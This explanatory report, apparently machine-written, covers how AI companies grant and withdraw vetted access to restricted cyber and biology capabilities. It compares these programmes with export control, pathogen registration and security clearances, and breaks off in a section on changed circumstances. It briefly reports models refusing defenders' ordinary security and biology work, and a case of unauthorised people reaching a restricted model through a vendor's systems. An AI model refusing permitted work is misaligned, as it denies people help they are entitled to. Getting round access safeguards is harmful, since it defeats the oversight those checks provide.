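# How to withdraw restricted AI capabilities from vetted users who lose trust

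## Restricted AI capabilities and the three older systems of vetted access

Under trusted access, an AI company gives some customers capabilities that it blocks for the general public. These restricted capabilities are mostly in cybersecurity and biology. The company first checks who the customer is and what they plan to do with the model, and a person or organisation that passes is called a vetted user. The company may later withdraw a capability, temporarily or permanently, because the user broke a rule, came under new ownership, or otherwise no longer matches the customer it approved.

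AI companies are new to managing vetted access, but the US government has long decided which foreign factories may receive sensitive technology without a licence for each shipment, which laboratories may hold dangerous pathogens, and which people may read classified documents. It has also had to withdraw these permissions in all three fields. Most of the experience a company could learn from comes from these systems, though they differ from a company's programme in ways that limit what it can adopt.

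### Why companies restrict some capabilities

Some AI capabilities are restricted because they are dual use. A model that can find a flaw in a program and show how to exploit it helps both the engineer who wants to repair the flaw and the intruder who wants to break in, and the two may type the same request. Anthropic (2026), in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, says this is why it puts conservative safeguards on the models it sells to everyone. A safeguard is any control that keeps a model from giving restricted help, such as a filter that screens requests or training that teaches the model to refuse.

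The worry grew in April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it generally. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could start fixing flaws before attackers had a similar model. OpenAI faced a similar decision in September with GPT-6 Astra. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at its "critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it may be able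 to find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities even in well-protected systems. OpenAI sold Astra to the public but kept its strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers.

Blocking also does harm, much of it to defenders. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, reported that the leading models often refused requests from security staff who tried them for their ordinary work. Biologists have the same complaint. OpenAI concedes, in its description of a *Life Science Research Special Access Program* for selected institutions, that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. Vetting lets a company avoid choosing between arming attackers and obstructing defenders, provided that it can tell them apart and can act when it has misjudged someone.

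### What a user gains on approval

Approving a user often changes the safeguards around a model rather than the model itself. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Claude Fable 5.1, which anyone can buy, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which only vetted users can buy, are the same model with different safeguards. Fable users may look for vulnerabilities in software, but when they ask for a working exploit or a penetration test (an authorised attack on a system to test its defences), the safeguards pass the request to one of Anthropic's Opus models.

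OpenAI uses automated filters to screen requests before and around the model, and also trains the model itself to refuse some requests. Its programme for defenders, Daybreak, has a lower tier called Blue and an upper tier called Red. When OpenAI launched the tiers in August 2026, Blue removed the filters for GPT-5.6 Sol, then its main general model, and Red offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, a separately trained model that also refuses less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports completion rates on a set of advanced requests, such as building chains of exploits or getting around a login. The ordinary model completed 1.5% of them, the same model with Blue access completed 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

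Anthropic's figures follow a similar pattern. *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each of ten multistage cyber operations. Without special access, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With the lowest tier of access, they stopped 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded.

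Both companies ran these tests themselves, and OpenAI's percentage measures how often the model responds, not how well. The specialised model's advantage was less consistent on tests of skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits, but it was worse at finding vulnerabilities and writing them up, and Sol scored higher on a harder exploit test with a standard limit on the number of turns. A vetted user therefore gains mostly permission, plus some extra skill in a few specialised tasks. The lower tiers give little permission for work on attack techniques and are useful mainly for everyday defensive work, such as analysing malware or responding to a break-in.

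A user who loses trusted access normally drops back to the public model and can still use it to review code and patch known flaws. Losing the whole account is a separate and much harsher measure.

### The two large cyber programmes

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access until October 6, 2026. It now has three access tiers, each with its own entry requirements and permitted uses, and has absorbed Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms.

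| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether vulnerabilities are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, simulated attacks | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
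| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfer networks | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

The entry requirements rise steeply. An individual who wants Defense Access must show a government photo ID, describe the work and possibly take a live selfie. An organisation must supply its legal name, address and registration number, and attest that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys (the credentials software uses to access the model) at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, Anthropic will also require phishing-resistant authentication and stop accepting long-lived keys.

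Red Team Access requires third-party evidence. A penetration-testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation, full membership of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, or recent credit for a vulnerability in the public CVE catalogue. Smaller firms without any of these need, among other things, a business registration at least a year old, two testers with offensive-security certificates, and a redacted report or client reference from the past twelve months. A company's in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Every applicant for this tier must also attest to background checks and to control over its staff's devices.

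For Specialized Access, Anthropic and the US government review each organisation together. The applicant has to show that it has authority to test such systems and that Red Team Access still blocks something it needs. Running a power grid is not enough by itself. Pogorelec notes that members of Project Glasswing move into this tier without fresh approval for the models they already use, so the programme's least restricted users include some who never went through its current review.

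Much of this vetting relies on the applicant's word. Anthropic checks identities and reads certificates, but the organisation itself attests to its security controls, and that attestation can become false within months. The customer also largely chooses the individual users. Once Anthropic has approved a company, the company's administrator assigns access to roles or to workspaces, which are separate areas within its account. In the two upper tiers, the administrator may add only members of the team named in the application. Approval covers work on the organisation's own systems, and a firm needs further approval for each service it wants to provide to clients. Anthropic generally requires users to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, but it exempts some organisations.

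Daybreak has a simpler set of tiers, but the rules for each are more complicated. Adults can apply for Blue as individuals. Red is open to organisations, with exceptions for a few individuals, but nobody can apply directly for an exception. OpenAI weighs the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risk, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. A company's administrator must approve and submit its application, and a purchase or commercial contract does not guarantee approval. Individual users have needed a hardware security key since September 2026. After approval, an administrator must still enable access, and users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, must also switch Daybreak on before they make a request.

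What each tier unlocks depends on the model. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and several earlier models, but on GPT-6.2 Astra a user needs Red for this. Red also opens GPT-5.6-Cyber, but not GPT-6 Cyber, a newer specialised model that OpenAI announced on November 5, 2026 and for which it approves organisations separately. A Blue user who moves to the latest model can therefore lose reduced refusals, and may complain of a withdrawal, even though OpenAI has made no decision about that user. OpenAI also bars the use of Daybreak in customer-facing products and sends firms that plan such products to a separate partner programme.

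### The life-science programmes

Access in biology is narrower and depends more on institutions. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* confirms that its public Fable models still block professional questions about biology and drug development. The company's Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted professionals Mythos 5.1 with safeguards suited to research and development, but keeps the safeguards in other fields. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and has enrolled the first participants. Approval in one field does not carry over to another, so members of the Cyber Verification Program still face the same biology safeguards as before.

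OpenAI has two main routes to vetted access. The first gives organisations its ordinary models for legitimate biological work. In *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, OpenAI asks applicants for a verifiable identity and affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The terms cover an organisation's channels for reporting misconduct, its controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person who oversees access. The contract also lets OpenAI suspend or end access at its sole discretion.

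The second route gives access to GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI built for drug discovery and related research. OpenAI launched it in April 2026 for qualified enterprise customers in the United States and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) names three principles for judging applicants: beneficial use, strong governance and safety oversight, and controlled access with enterprise-grade security. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a separate way for academic laboratories at US universities to get access. Joining an approved workspace does not automatically give a user access to the model.

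OpenAI thus mainly trusts organisations in both of its biology programmes. That makes sense because people mostly do biology in institutions that already have safety committees and supervisors. But OpenAI also depends on each institution to notice when one of its researchers misbehaves.

### Three older systems

Export control is the closest of the three to the AI programmes in subject, because it also covers technology with civilian and military uses. US law requires a licence to send certain goods, software and technical knowledge to certain destinations. In 2007 the Commerce Department bureau that runs these controls created a status for trusted foreign buyers, the validated end-user (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2007). The bureau wanted to ease sales to civilian companies in China without helping the Chinese military. A committee from several government departments reviewed each company's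 request against several criteria, including a record of purely civil use. The government put approved companies on a published list, and exporters could send them specified items without a licence for each shipment. Each approval covers named items for a named recipient, and the government can narrow or remove it.

The same bureau also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign parties whose activities the government considers contrary to US security or foreign policy interests. Exporters need a licence to send them items that other buyers in the same country might receive without one, and the bureau often refuses. A factory that loses validated status returns to the ordinary licensing rules, whereas a factory on the Entity List faces stricter rules than one that was never vetted. For an AI company, ending a vetted user's access to restricted capabilities resembles the first and banning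 the user from all its products resembles the second, so the grounds for one need not justify the other.

Select agents are dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as the Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax, that US law allows only approved individuals at registered institutions to hold. Congress laid the basis for the current rules in 2002, the year after someone killed five Americans by mailing anthrax spores. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the system. Each institution registers for particular agents and particular work, and appoints a responsible official who answers for its compliance.

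Even at a registered institution, each person who will have access to a select agent must first undergo a security risk assessment, in which the FBI searches its databases for anything that legally disqualifies them, such as certain criminal records. The FBI reports what it finds, and one of the two agencies then grants or denies access. The agencies can suspend or revoke an institution's registration, and they can also end one person's access while the laboratory keeps working. An AI company that approves an organisation and lets its administrator choose the users is checking the institution but has, at best, a weak check on individuals.

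Security clearances, by contrast, begin with the individual. A clearance is an official finding that a person is eligible to see classified information up to a certain level (Confidential, Secret or Top Secret). Federal agencies make the finding after a background investigation covering matters such as money troubles, foreign ties and past conduct. The responsible agency can later suspend or revoke the clearance.

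A clearance makes a person eligible to see classified information, but they must also have a need to know, which means that someone who holds the information has judged that they require it for a specific official task. The government ends a clearance because it has come to doubt the person, whereas a need to know ends with the project, even if nobody has done anything wrong. AI companies use parts of this second test. OpenAI approves organisations for GPT-6 Cyber one by one, and Anthropic advises customers to give Specialized Access only to the small group whose work the tier below still blocks. A company that took the idea further could close many unused grants of access without accusing anyone, and it would need far less proof.

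### Downgrade, suspension and revocation

People use "losing access" for three measures that differ in how long they last and what the user must do next. A penetration-testing firm with Red Team Access can illustrate all three.

Under Anthropic's rules, if the firm exceeds its limit of 75 people, all its workspaces in Claude Console, Anthropic's platform for developers, lose access. Access returns without a new application once the firm is back within the limit. This is a suspension, a temporary stop while someone corrects a fault or checks the facts.

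Suppose instead that the firm stops running attack simulations and keeps only a team that responds to break-ins. The firm no longer has a reason to develop exploits, so Anthropic moves it to Defense Access, which still covers everything the firm needs for its current work. This is a downgrade, meaning a move to a lower tier or a narrower permitted use.

Finally, suppose the firm sells its clients direct use of the model without approval, which Anthropic treats as grounds for removal from the programme. If Anthropic removes the firm, that is a revocation, which ends the grant. The firm must apply again or win an appeal to get it back.

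A company can revoke access without first using the other two measures, and a suspension need not lead to further action. The distinction matters most when the facts are unclear. A company that can only grant or revoke access must then either leave a user it doubts with full access or revoke it on thin evidence. Anthropic's terms say the company may "review, narrow, or withdraw" access when it sees activity that violates its policies, but they don't specify which of the three a given violation will bring.

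### Where the comparison is weak

The older systems rest on public authority. Statutes govern exports and select agents, and presidential orders set most of the rules on clearances. Violating the rules of any of the three can be a crime. For example, a scientist who keeps a select agent without registration can go to prison. An AI company relies on a contract, so it can close the account and perhaps sue for damages, but it cannot search an office or compel a former user to hand anything over.

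Government systems of vetted access also follow public procedures. Before the Bureau of Industry and Security created validated end-user status, it published a draft and received 57 comments totalling more than 1,000 pages. Partly in response, it cut the number of control-list entries covered by a new military-use restriction from 47 to 31 and dropped a proposed standard for reviewing licences after agreeing that it was too broad. A company can change its access tiers by publishing a blog post. That speed is useful when a model's abilities jump from one month to the next, but it gives users little chance to object to a bad rule before it applies to them.

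Unlike a licensing office, Anthropic and OpenAI sell the access that they police, so they have a financial incentive to be lenient with a large customer who breaks a rule. They may also be less patient than the facts warrant with a customer who competes with them. None of the published entry rules favours big spenders, and OpenAI expressly denies that a purchase secures access. The incentives still exist, and they are strongest in borderline cases, where an outsider would find their influence hardest to detect.

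A laboratory that loses its registration has no other lawful way to hold the pathogen, but a firm that loses Daybreak can apply to Anthropic the next day. A withdrawal by one company therefore protects the public less than a government's would, and it also does less harm to a user who did not deserve it. The companies' vetting is also lighter. A decision on Defense Access should take two days, which is too short for a background investigation, so a company should expect to learn some things after approval that a clearance investigator would have found beforehand. However, because the model runs on computers operated by the company or its cloud partners, the company can cut off further use in moments, without sending anyone to collect a vial or a machine.

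At the highest level of access, private and public power are becoming harder to separate. The US government helps review applicants for Specialized Access, helped develop Anthropic's life-science programme, and intervened more directly in June 2026 through an export order. Anthropic still signs the contract and turns access on or off. A user who loses access at this level may struggle to learn whether the company or the government stopped trusting them.

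## Building access that can be withdrawn

A company's ability to withdraw access cleanly depends mostly on choices it made when granting that access. If a customer's thirty people and six automated systems share one API key, the company can stop all of them or none. If the contract mentions only termination, the customer can dispute any milder measure. The company can easily avoid both problems before it grants access, when the customer wants something and will accept conditions.

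### Steps between full access and a ban

Organisations that apply for OpenAI's cyber programme accept the *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, which lets OpenAI take any action it deems necessary, in its sole discretion, to protect its services or business. The addendum expressly allows OpenAI to suspend or end access without a refund, ask for more documents before access continues, and add new requirements or limits. OpenAI can therefore keep a firm's access running while the firm proves, for example, that a client authorised a test.

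Anthropic also claims sole discretion to review, narrow or withdraw access, but only "if we see activity that violates our policies". A firm that changes owners or finishes the project it needed the model for hasn't violated those policies, so Anthropic would have to find authority to withdraw access elsewhere in its terms. OpenAI's wording covers both cases, and because it includes "its business", it also covers motives unrelated to safety.

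Broad discretion helps a company respond to threats nobody foresaw, but it doesn't help users predict what will happen or outsiders check that similar cases were treated alike. A company could keep its discretion and still publish the order in which it normally uses its measures. It might start by asking for documents, then add a condition, narrow the permitted subjects, lower the user's tier, suspend access, revoke it and, in the worst cases, close the account.

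The middle steps are possible only if the controls for them exist. OpenAI already has one such control. According to its troubleshooting guide for Daybreak, organisations that use GPT-6 Cyber must send their requests from network addresses on an approved list. OpenAI could make the same rule a condition of access for a customer whose credentials seem to be spreading.

Narrowing access by subject is harder, because the safeguards have to tell subjects apart. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) offers one way to divide biology. It sorts 542 test prompts into three sets: knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe, dual-use biomedical research that verified scientists might receive, and related biology that no model should refuse. It also tags the prompts that concern select agents. The prompts were written to test refusals, but a developer whose safeguards followed the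 same divisions could stop helping a laboratory with select agents and keep helping with its general virology. If the safeguards recognise only "biology", the developer has to withdraw help with the whole subject.

### Choosing what to switch off

A company can withdraw access from a person, a project, a whole organisation or a linked cloud account. The two cyber programmes handle each of these differently, and withdrawing access from any one of them can miss something.

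| Unit | How it gets access | What a withdrawal can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Person | By role in Claude Enterprise and Codex, or by workspace membership in Claude Console | Shared keys that the person copied |
| Project or workspace | After approval, the customer's own administrators turn on Daybreak for chosen API projects, or assign an Anthropic tier to chosen workspaces | The same people at work in another project |
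| Organisation | The company approves each organisation's account | A sister account with its own approval |
| Linked cloud account | Anthropic's customers can link up to ten Google Cloud projects or AWS accounts | Accounts that the customer linked after approval |

It is usually best to withdraw access from the smallest unit that contains the problem. If one tester attacks a system without permission, the tester's colleagues shouldn't lose their tools. On Claude Team plans, however, access applies to every user and can't be split. Unless the customer removes the tester from its account, Anthropic must either leave the tester with access or cut off the whole team.

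A problem administrator is harder to isolate. Anthropic's *Workspaces* guide explains that a customer cannot remove an organisation administrator from a workspace without first taking away that role, which may be awkward if the administrator owns the firm.

Both companies bar customers from enabling restricted capabilities in the default project or workspace, where ordinary work tends to be done. This makes later withdrawal less disruptive. Anthropic also advises customers with several tiers to keep each grant in its own workspace, role or cloud account.

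Revoking access by organisation can also leave gaps. Anthropic treats a company's Claude account and its Claude Console account as separate organisations, and approval of one does not carry over to the other. If a company is approved on both, revoking one approval leaves the other in place. A developer can close that gap by recording approvals under the customer's legal name and listing every account under that name.

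### Credentials and grants that expire

Under Anthropic's rule for Defense Access, an API key lasts at most seven days. If a former employee copies a key, it will stop working within a week even if nobody notices the theft, and after three and a half days on average if thefts are spread evenly over the key's life. The limit protects against forgotten and stolen keys, but not against an administrator whom Anthropic no longer trusts, because the administrator can create another key.

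The two upper tiers already require customers to turn off API keys, and Defense Access will stop allowing them on December 15. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* describes the replacement. The customer's software presents a signed token from the customer's own identity system. Anthropic verifies the token, checks it against the customer's rules, and issues a short-lived access token with limited permissions. Anthropic logs every exchange and request. Deleting the rule or the program's service account (an identity for a program rather than a person) stops the program from getting new tokens, though its last one may work until it expires.

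How easily access can be withdrawn also depends on who owns the key. Anthropic ties personal and service-account keys to an identity, and they stop working when the customer removes that identity from the organisation. Workspace keys, an older type, are not tied to their user's membership, so a tester who leaves with a copy can go on using it until it expires or somebody deactivates it.

A firm can replace its credentials every week for years without anyone reviewing whether it should still have access. Only an expiry date on the grant of access itself forces that review, but neither Anthropic's programme page nor OpenAI's addendum sets a date when an approved organisation must reapply. This omission is common. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten programmes that give researchers AI models or computing power, and found that six did not state how long access lasts.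 Most of the ten provide credits, seats or computing time rather than restricted capabilities, so the finding is only indirect evidence about vetted access, although the sample did include Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program.

Pathogen approvals and export licences both have fixed terms. Under the federal select-agent regulations, a laboratory's registration and an individual's approval each last at most three years, and the individual must undergo a new security risk assessment to continue. An export licence normally lasts four years. To keep shipping after that, the exporter must file a new application, which officials judge by the policy then in force. A buyer can therefore lose supply because policy towards its country has changed, even if its own conduct is the same.

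Renewal also requires users to show that their original reason for access still holds, instead of requiring the company to find a reason to remove them. If a user abandons a grant, it ends without the company accusing them of anything. However, yearly renewals would add to the review queue, and Anthropic already misses its two-week target for Red Team Access. A defender's grant could also lapse while they are responding to a break-in because the company was slow to review their renewal. The company could avoid this by keeping the old grant active while a timely application is pending.

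OpenAI has a partial form of renewal, perhaps unintentionally. It approves organisations separately for GPT-6 Cyber, and on February 1, 2027 it will remove the older GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API. Customers who have to change models may need a new approval, which would let OpenAI review them again. The timing of that review depends on product releases, not on how risky the customer has become.

### Records and the duty to report changes

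A company that keeps no record of use may miss misuse and cannot show a user why it acted. Anthropic already exempts some organisations from its retention rule, and it is preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let eligible customers store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. This should help customers who have promised confidentiality to their own clients. But a customer under suspicion could hold the evidence about itself, so the contract needs to require the customer to preserve the records after access ends and to let Anthropic read them.

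Access through cloud platforms can weaken oversight further. Anthropic's programme requires human review of automated safety flags by default, but Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, does not yet support it. For now, Anthropic limits the programme on Bedrock to organisations with a retention exemption, whose use it can see least.

Some changes never show up in a log. OpenAI's addendum requires customers to report any material change to the information in their application, and treats failure to report one as a material breach, as it does a false answer. Customers must also report immediately if they reasonably suspect that someone has misused their credentials. The addendum does not define "material" or set a deadline in days for reporting ordinary changes. The duty covers only what the application asked, so if the form never asked who owns the company, a sale could leave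 every answer accurate and not have to be reported.

Anthropic's *Claude Partner Network Agreement* goes further, requiring commercial partners to immediately report government investigations into their business or personnel, including any that involve sanctions or export controls. A developer could ask the same of vetted users. The select-agent rules go further still, since a laboratory that ends someone's access to pathogens must tell the government at once and give the reason. OpenAI's addendum, by contrast, would require a firm to report a tester who misused the model, but not one it had fired for stealing from a client by other means.

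Someone must also be responsible for users who join after approval. In Lavinda's sample of ten programmes, one AI-assisted reading found five that did not say who was liable for use and for added participants, and a separate reading found seven. OpenAI's addendum explicitly makes the customer responsible for everything that happens under its approved credentials. The customer must also cover third-party claims against OpenAI if anyone uses those credentials in breach of the addendum.

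### One cut-off, step by step

Suppose Anthropic decides to end a penetration-testing firm's Red Team Access. The firm works through Claude Console, has linked two Google Cloud projects, and runs agents overnight. An agent is a model that carries out a long task by itself using software tools.

Anthropic begins by listing every route the firm has to the restricted capabilities: its workspaces and service accounts, both cloud projects, any account on another company's product built on Claude, and any service that Anthropic has approved the firm to sell. Anthropic must also stop the firm from opening new routes during the withdrawal, because an approved customer can link more cloud accounts and add people from its named team without a new application.

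Anthropic then has to choose between removing the permission and removing the credentials. Because its tiers attach to a workspace, switching off the tier can leave the firm's ordinary access in place. If someone has stolen the credentials, Anthropic has to remove those as well. Archiving the workspace immediately deactivates it and any API keys it contains, while preserving the historical data. Archiving is permanent, so it is a poor way to impose a suspension that may be short.

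Even a simple switch can take time to work. OpenAI tells customers to allow up to about 15 minutes for a change to an API project to take effect, and up to about 10 for a change to a role in Codex. An agent that sends a request every ten seconds could send 90 more in those 15 minutes. This delay hardly matters when a firm has let a certificate lapse, but it could matter a great deal during an attack, when the provider would need a faster emergency block.

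If the system checks permission only at the start of a session, an agent that started yesterday may keep its access, so the system needs to check every request. The model runs on the developer's side, but an agent's tools often run on the customer's machines, where a script can keep running after the model stops responding. An authorised test that stops halfway may also leave test accounts or software on a client's systems. Unless Anthropic suspects an attack, it should block only new tasks at first, so that the firm running the test can clean up.

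The linked projects also involve the cloud provider. Customers turn on their tier separately for each cloud account, and Mythos models reach customers on cloud platforms about five business days after approval. Anthropic doesn't say how long removal takes. A developer should agree on a removal time with each cloud provider in advance, because it may have to rely on the provider's controls as well as its own.

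Resold services need separate treatment. Anthropic can approve a firm to run a managed service, in which the firm's staff use Claude and clients receive only finished work. If Anthropic cuts off the firm, every client loses the service on the same day. If Anthropic distrusts only one client, that client has no account to close, so Anthropic must tell the firm to drop the client.

The company then has to confirm that access has stopped. Anthropic lets customers list API keys by status (active, archived, expired or inactive), which shows whether any are still active. OpenAI advises customers to test access with a direct request, because its list of available models may leave some out. A test request can also help show that access has ended, but a refusal alone is weak evidence. Blue access barely raised the completion rate in OpenAI's tests of advanced cyber requests, so a user who still has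 Blue gets almost as many refusals on them as one who has lost it. A company needs to check the permission record for each route, wait out the delay, send a test request, and watch the logs for any further restricted use.

### Suppliers and new accounts

A complete list of the firm's own access routes can still miss one that runs through a supplier. In April 2026, VPN Central's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment* relayed a Bloomberg report that a small private online group had reached Claude Mythos Preview through an outside vendor's systems on the day Anthropic announced the model. Anthropic said it was investigating and had seen no evidence that the problem had spread beyond the vendor's environment. The account is second-hand and does not establish how long the access lasted or whether anyone had fully ended it.

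Anthropic had never approved these people, so it had no approval to revoke and could act only on the vendor's access. Each supplier therefore needs its own credentials and workspace, so that a developer can cut off one supplier without cutting off the rest. Contracts can help a little. OpenAI forbids customers to share approved credentials with third parties, and Anthropic tells organisations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply for its own access.

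A user who has lost access may also return under a new account. Anthropic's *Creating and managing Workspaces in the Claude Console* notes that one email address can create only one Console organisation, but anyone can get another email address. The identity check is a better barrier, because Anthropic could record a revocation against the person or company it verified instead of the account. A company's owners could register a new one, but a small testing firm without other proof must have been registered for at least a year before it can get Red Team Access, which would delay some firms that close and re-form.

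An individual is harder to track because a tester who loses access at one firm may join another approved firm whose administrator doesn't know about the revocation. To catch this, a developer would have to check users' names against its own record of revocations. If the customer chooses the users, the developer may never have verified those names.

### Telling other companies

None of these measures stops a user from going to another developer. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose in *Know Your Scientist* that when one provider of biological AI tools revokes access for misuse, it should add the person or institution to a registry that other providers can read. They argue that revocation deters little if a user can immediately move to a rival, and that providers who fear losing customers may hesitate to revoke access.

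Governments share some of this information through public lists. Any company can check an applicant against the Entity List, the Treasury's sanctions list and the State Department's list of foreign terrorist organisations. Feldman and colleagues would exclude everyone on these lists, along with anyone convicted under biological-weapons laws. Because the lists are public, a party can find out that it is on one and contest the decision. But they cover only cases that a government has taken up, so a tester who misused a model at work probably won't be on any of them.

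Clearance records are closed to the public, but federal agencies enter their decisions in shared databases, which other agencies consult before they accept a person's clearance. Applicants must also state on the standard questionnaire whether any agency has ever denied, suspended or revoked their clearance. AI companies could start asking a similar question now, without a shared database or an agreement with a competitor. Under OpenAI's addendum, a false answer would already be a material breach.

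If a list of approved parties has no published eligibility criteria, an organisation dropped from it might not know which requirement it had failed. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* describes a federal framework under which roughly 100 organisations have access to frontier AI without any such published criteria.

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, signed an agreement to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*. The Forum gives "potential threat actors" as an example of a threat, which could cover a hacking group that several companies have noticed but doesn't obviously cover a customer who broke one company's rules. Neither Anthropic's programme page nor OpenAI's addendum provides for telling other developers about a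 revocation.

The law may discourage companies from going further. Under US antitrust law, an agreement among competitors to refuse a customer can amount to an illegal boycott. The risk is lower if companies exchange facts and each decides for itself than if a listing leads automatically to refusal. Feldman and colleagues want an institution that loses the trust of the major platforms to lose, in effect, access to the whole field. A specific US law lets the banks they take as a model exchange information on suspected money laundering. Privacy law also matters when a list names individuals. In Europe, a company needs a lawful basis to share such data, and the people concerned can generally ask to see it and have errors corrected, which makes it difficult to keep the list secret.

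Even a lawful registry would need to record the reason for each entry. OpenAI can withdraw an individual's approval if they no longer have a qualifying hardware key. It has also removed Blue access from some users because of a fault in its own verification process. If the registry recorded only "revoked", both groups would look like attackers to every other developer. The registry should include only findings of misuse that a person has reviewed.

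### What published proposals leave out

Published proposals for tiered access cover admission in much more detail than withdrawal. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sorts tools into four risk levels, with no checks at the lowest and a review of the user's project plans at the highest. Carter and Butchello favour API access for higher-risk tools because a developer cannot retrieve a model after releasing its code, data and weights. Every cut-off described above depends on the developer keeping control of the model. The paper's recommendations do not cover how to end a user's access, but they include standard licensing agreements, which could contain terms for doing so.

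In *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt call the companies' cyber programmes important but limited in scope, and want the federal government to set up its own. A government programme would need the same means of withdrawing access, including a way to revoke it for accounts on systems that private companies run.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list revocation among the controls that a developer keeps by hosting a model, along with monitoring, throttling, patching and retirement. They also give it a place in a formula for how widely a developer may offer a system:

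B = max{X : R(C, A, D, K) ≤ R_max}

X is the breadth of access, from 0 for none to 1 for unrestricted. R is the expected risk, which depends on the system's capability (C), its autonomy (A), the possible consequences in its field (D) and the strength of control over its users (K). R_max is the most risk a regulator will accept, and B is the widest access that keeps R within that limit. K includes revocation, identity checks, logging and patching. If withdrawal is slow or easy to evade, K falls and fewer people can safely have the capability. Toh and Jain do not explain how to measure K or specify triggers, notice or appeals for revocation.

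Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends a fast track for researchers' appeals. Feldman and colleagues give the fullest account of revocation. Under their proposal, users would lose access for misrepresentation, for getting round safety measures, or for producing outputs that do not fit their declared research. A person would have to review each case before any suspension or revocation, and an institution that repeatedly vouched for problem users could lose access altogether.

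They leave review times and appeals to each provider, because providers differ in the threats they face and the resources they have. This is reasonable for review times but harder to defend for appeals if the providers also share a registry. A scientist whom one provider wrongly lists could then lose access everywhere and have only that provider's appeals process to rely on.

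## Events that should trigger a review

A trigger is an event that opens a review of a user's access or ends the access automatically. A penetration-testing firm can set one off by losing a security key, changing owners, or breaking into a hospital's network without permission. A developer that responds to all three in the same way will either treat the lost key too harshly or act too slowly on the break-in. The triggers in the AI programmes and the older systems fall into five kinds, and each calls for a different first response.

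| Kind of trigger | Example in an AI programme | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Lapsed requirement | A user removes the only qualifying hardware key | Stop access automatically and restore it once the user fixes the fault |
| Changed circumstances | A new owner buys a testing firm | Check whether the approval still fits |
| Suspected misuse | A tester builds an exploit for a system outside the agreed test | Have a person examine the use and ask for proof of authorisation |
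| Refusal to cooperate with a check | A customer won't produce records of a flagged task | Set a deadline, then narrow access in steps |
| Failure to report an incident | A firm conceals the theft of its credentials | Review the firm's controls as well as the theft |

### Lapsed requirements

Lapses are the easiest triggers to handle, because software can detect them without anyone having to judge the user's honesty. Anthropic counts every organisation administrator towards the seat limit, so a firm using all 75 Red Team seats loses access in every workspace if it appoints one more administrator to handle billing. Refusing the 76th seat would enforce the same limit without interrupting anyone's work.

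Defense Access stops allowing API keys on December 15. A workspace stays inactive until it meets its tier's requirements, so customers that still rely on keys that day will probably lose access, and there could be many of them.

At OpenAI, individuals can lose Daybreak approval if they turn off Advanced Account Security, a stricter set of sign-in rules, or have no qualifying hardware key left on the account. To regain it, they must fix the fault, verify their identity again and reapply, and OpenAI may refuse them. This is closer to a revocation than a suspension. The new identity check makes sense, because a thief who took over an account might remove the owner's key, and OpenAI can't assume that whoever registers a new key is the person it approved. It is harder to see why the user should also need a new decision about work that OpenAI has already approved.

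OpenAI is more lenient with users who only lose a key. Starting account recovery doesn't in itself remove Daybreak access, although the user must wait 48 hours to complete the recovery. A user who has registered two qualifying keys can lose one and still meet the requirement.

Some lapses are dangerous in themselves. In 2019, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) halted work at the Army's Fort Detrick laboratory, partly because of problems with its wastewater treatment. After a lapse like this, someone has to inspect the repair before access is restored.

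### Changed circumstances

An approval depends on the user's employer, owner, location and work. When one of these changes, the developer needs to ask whether it would approve the user today, even if the user has done nothing wrong. A tester who leaves a bank's security team for a start-up no longer has the bank's systems to test or its managers to answer to. A Daybreak user may move to a country where OpenAI doesn't offer the programme.

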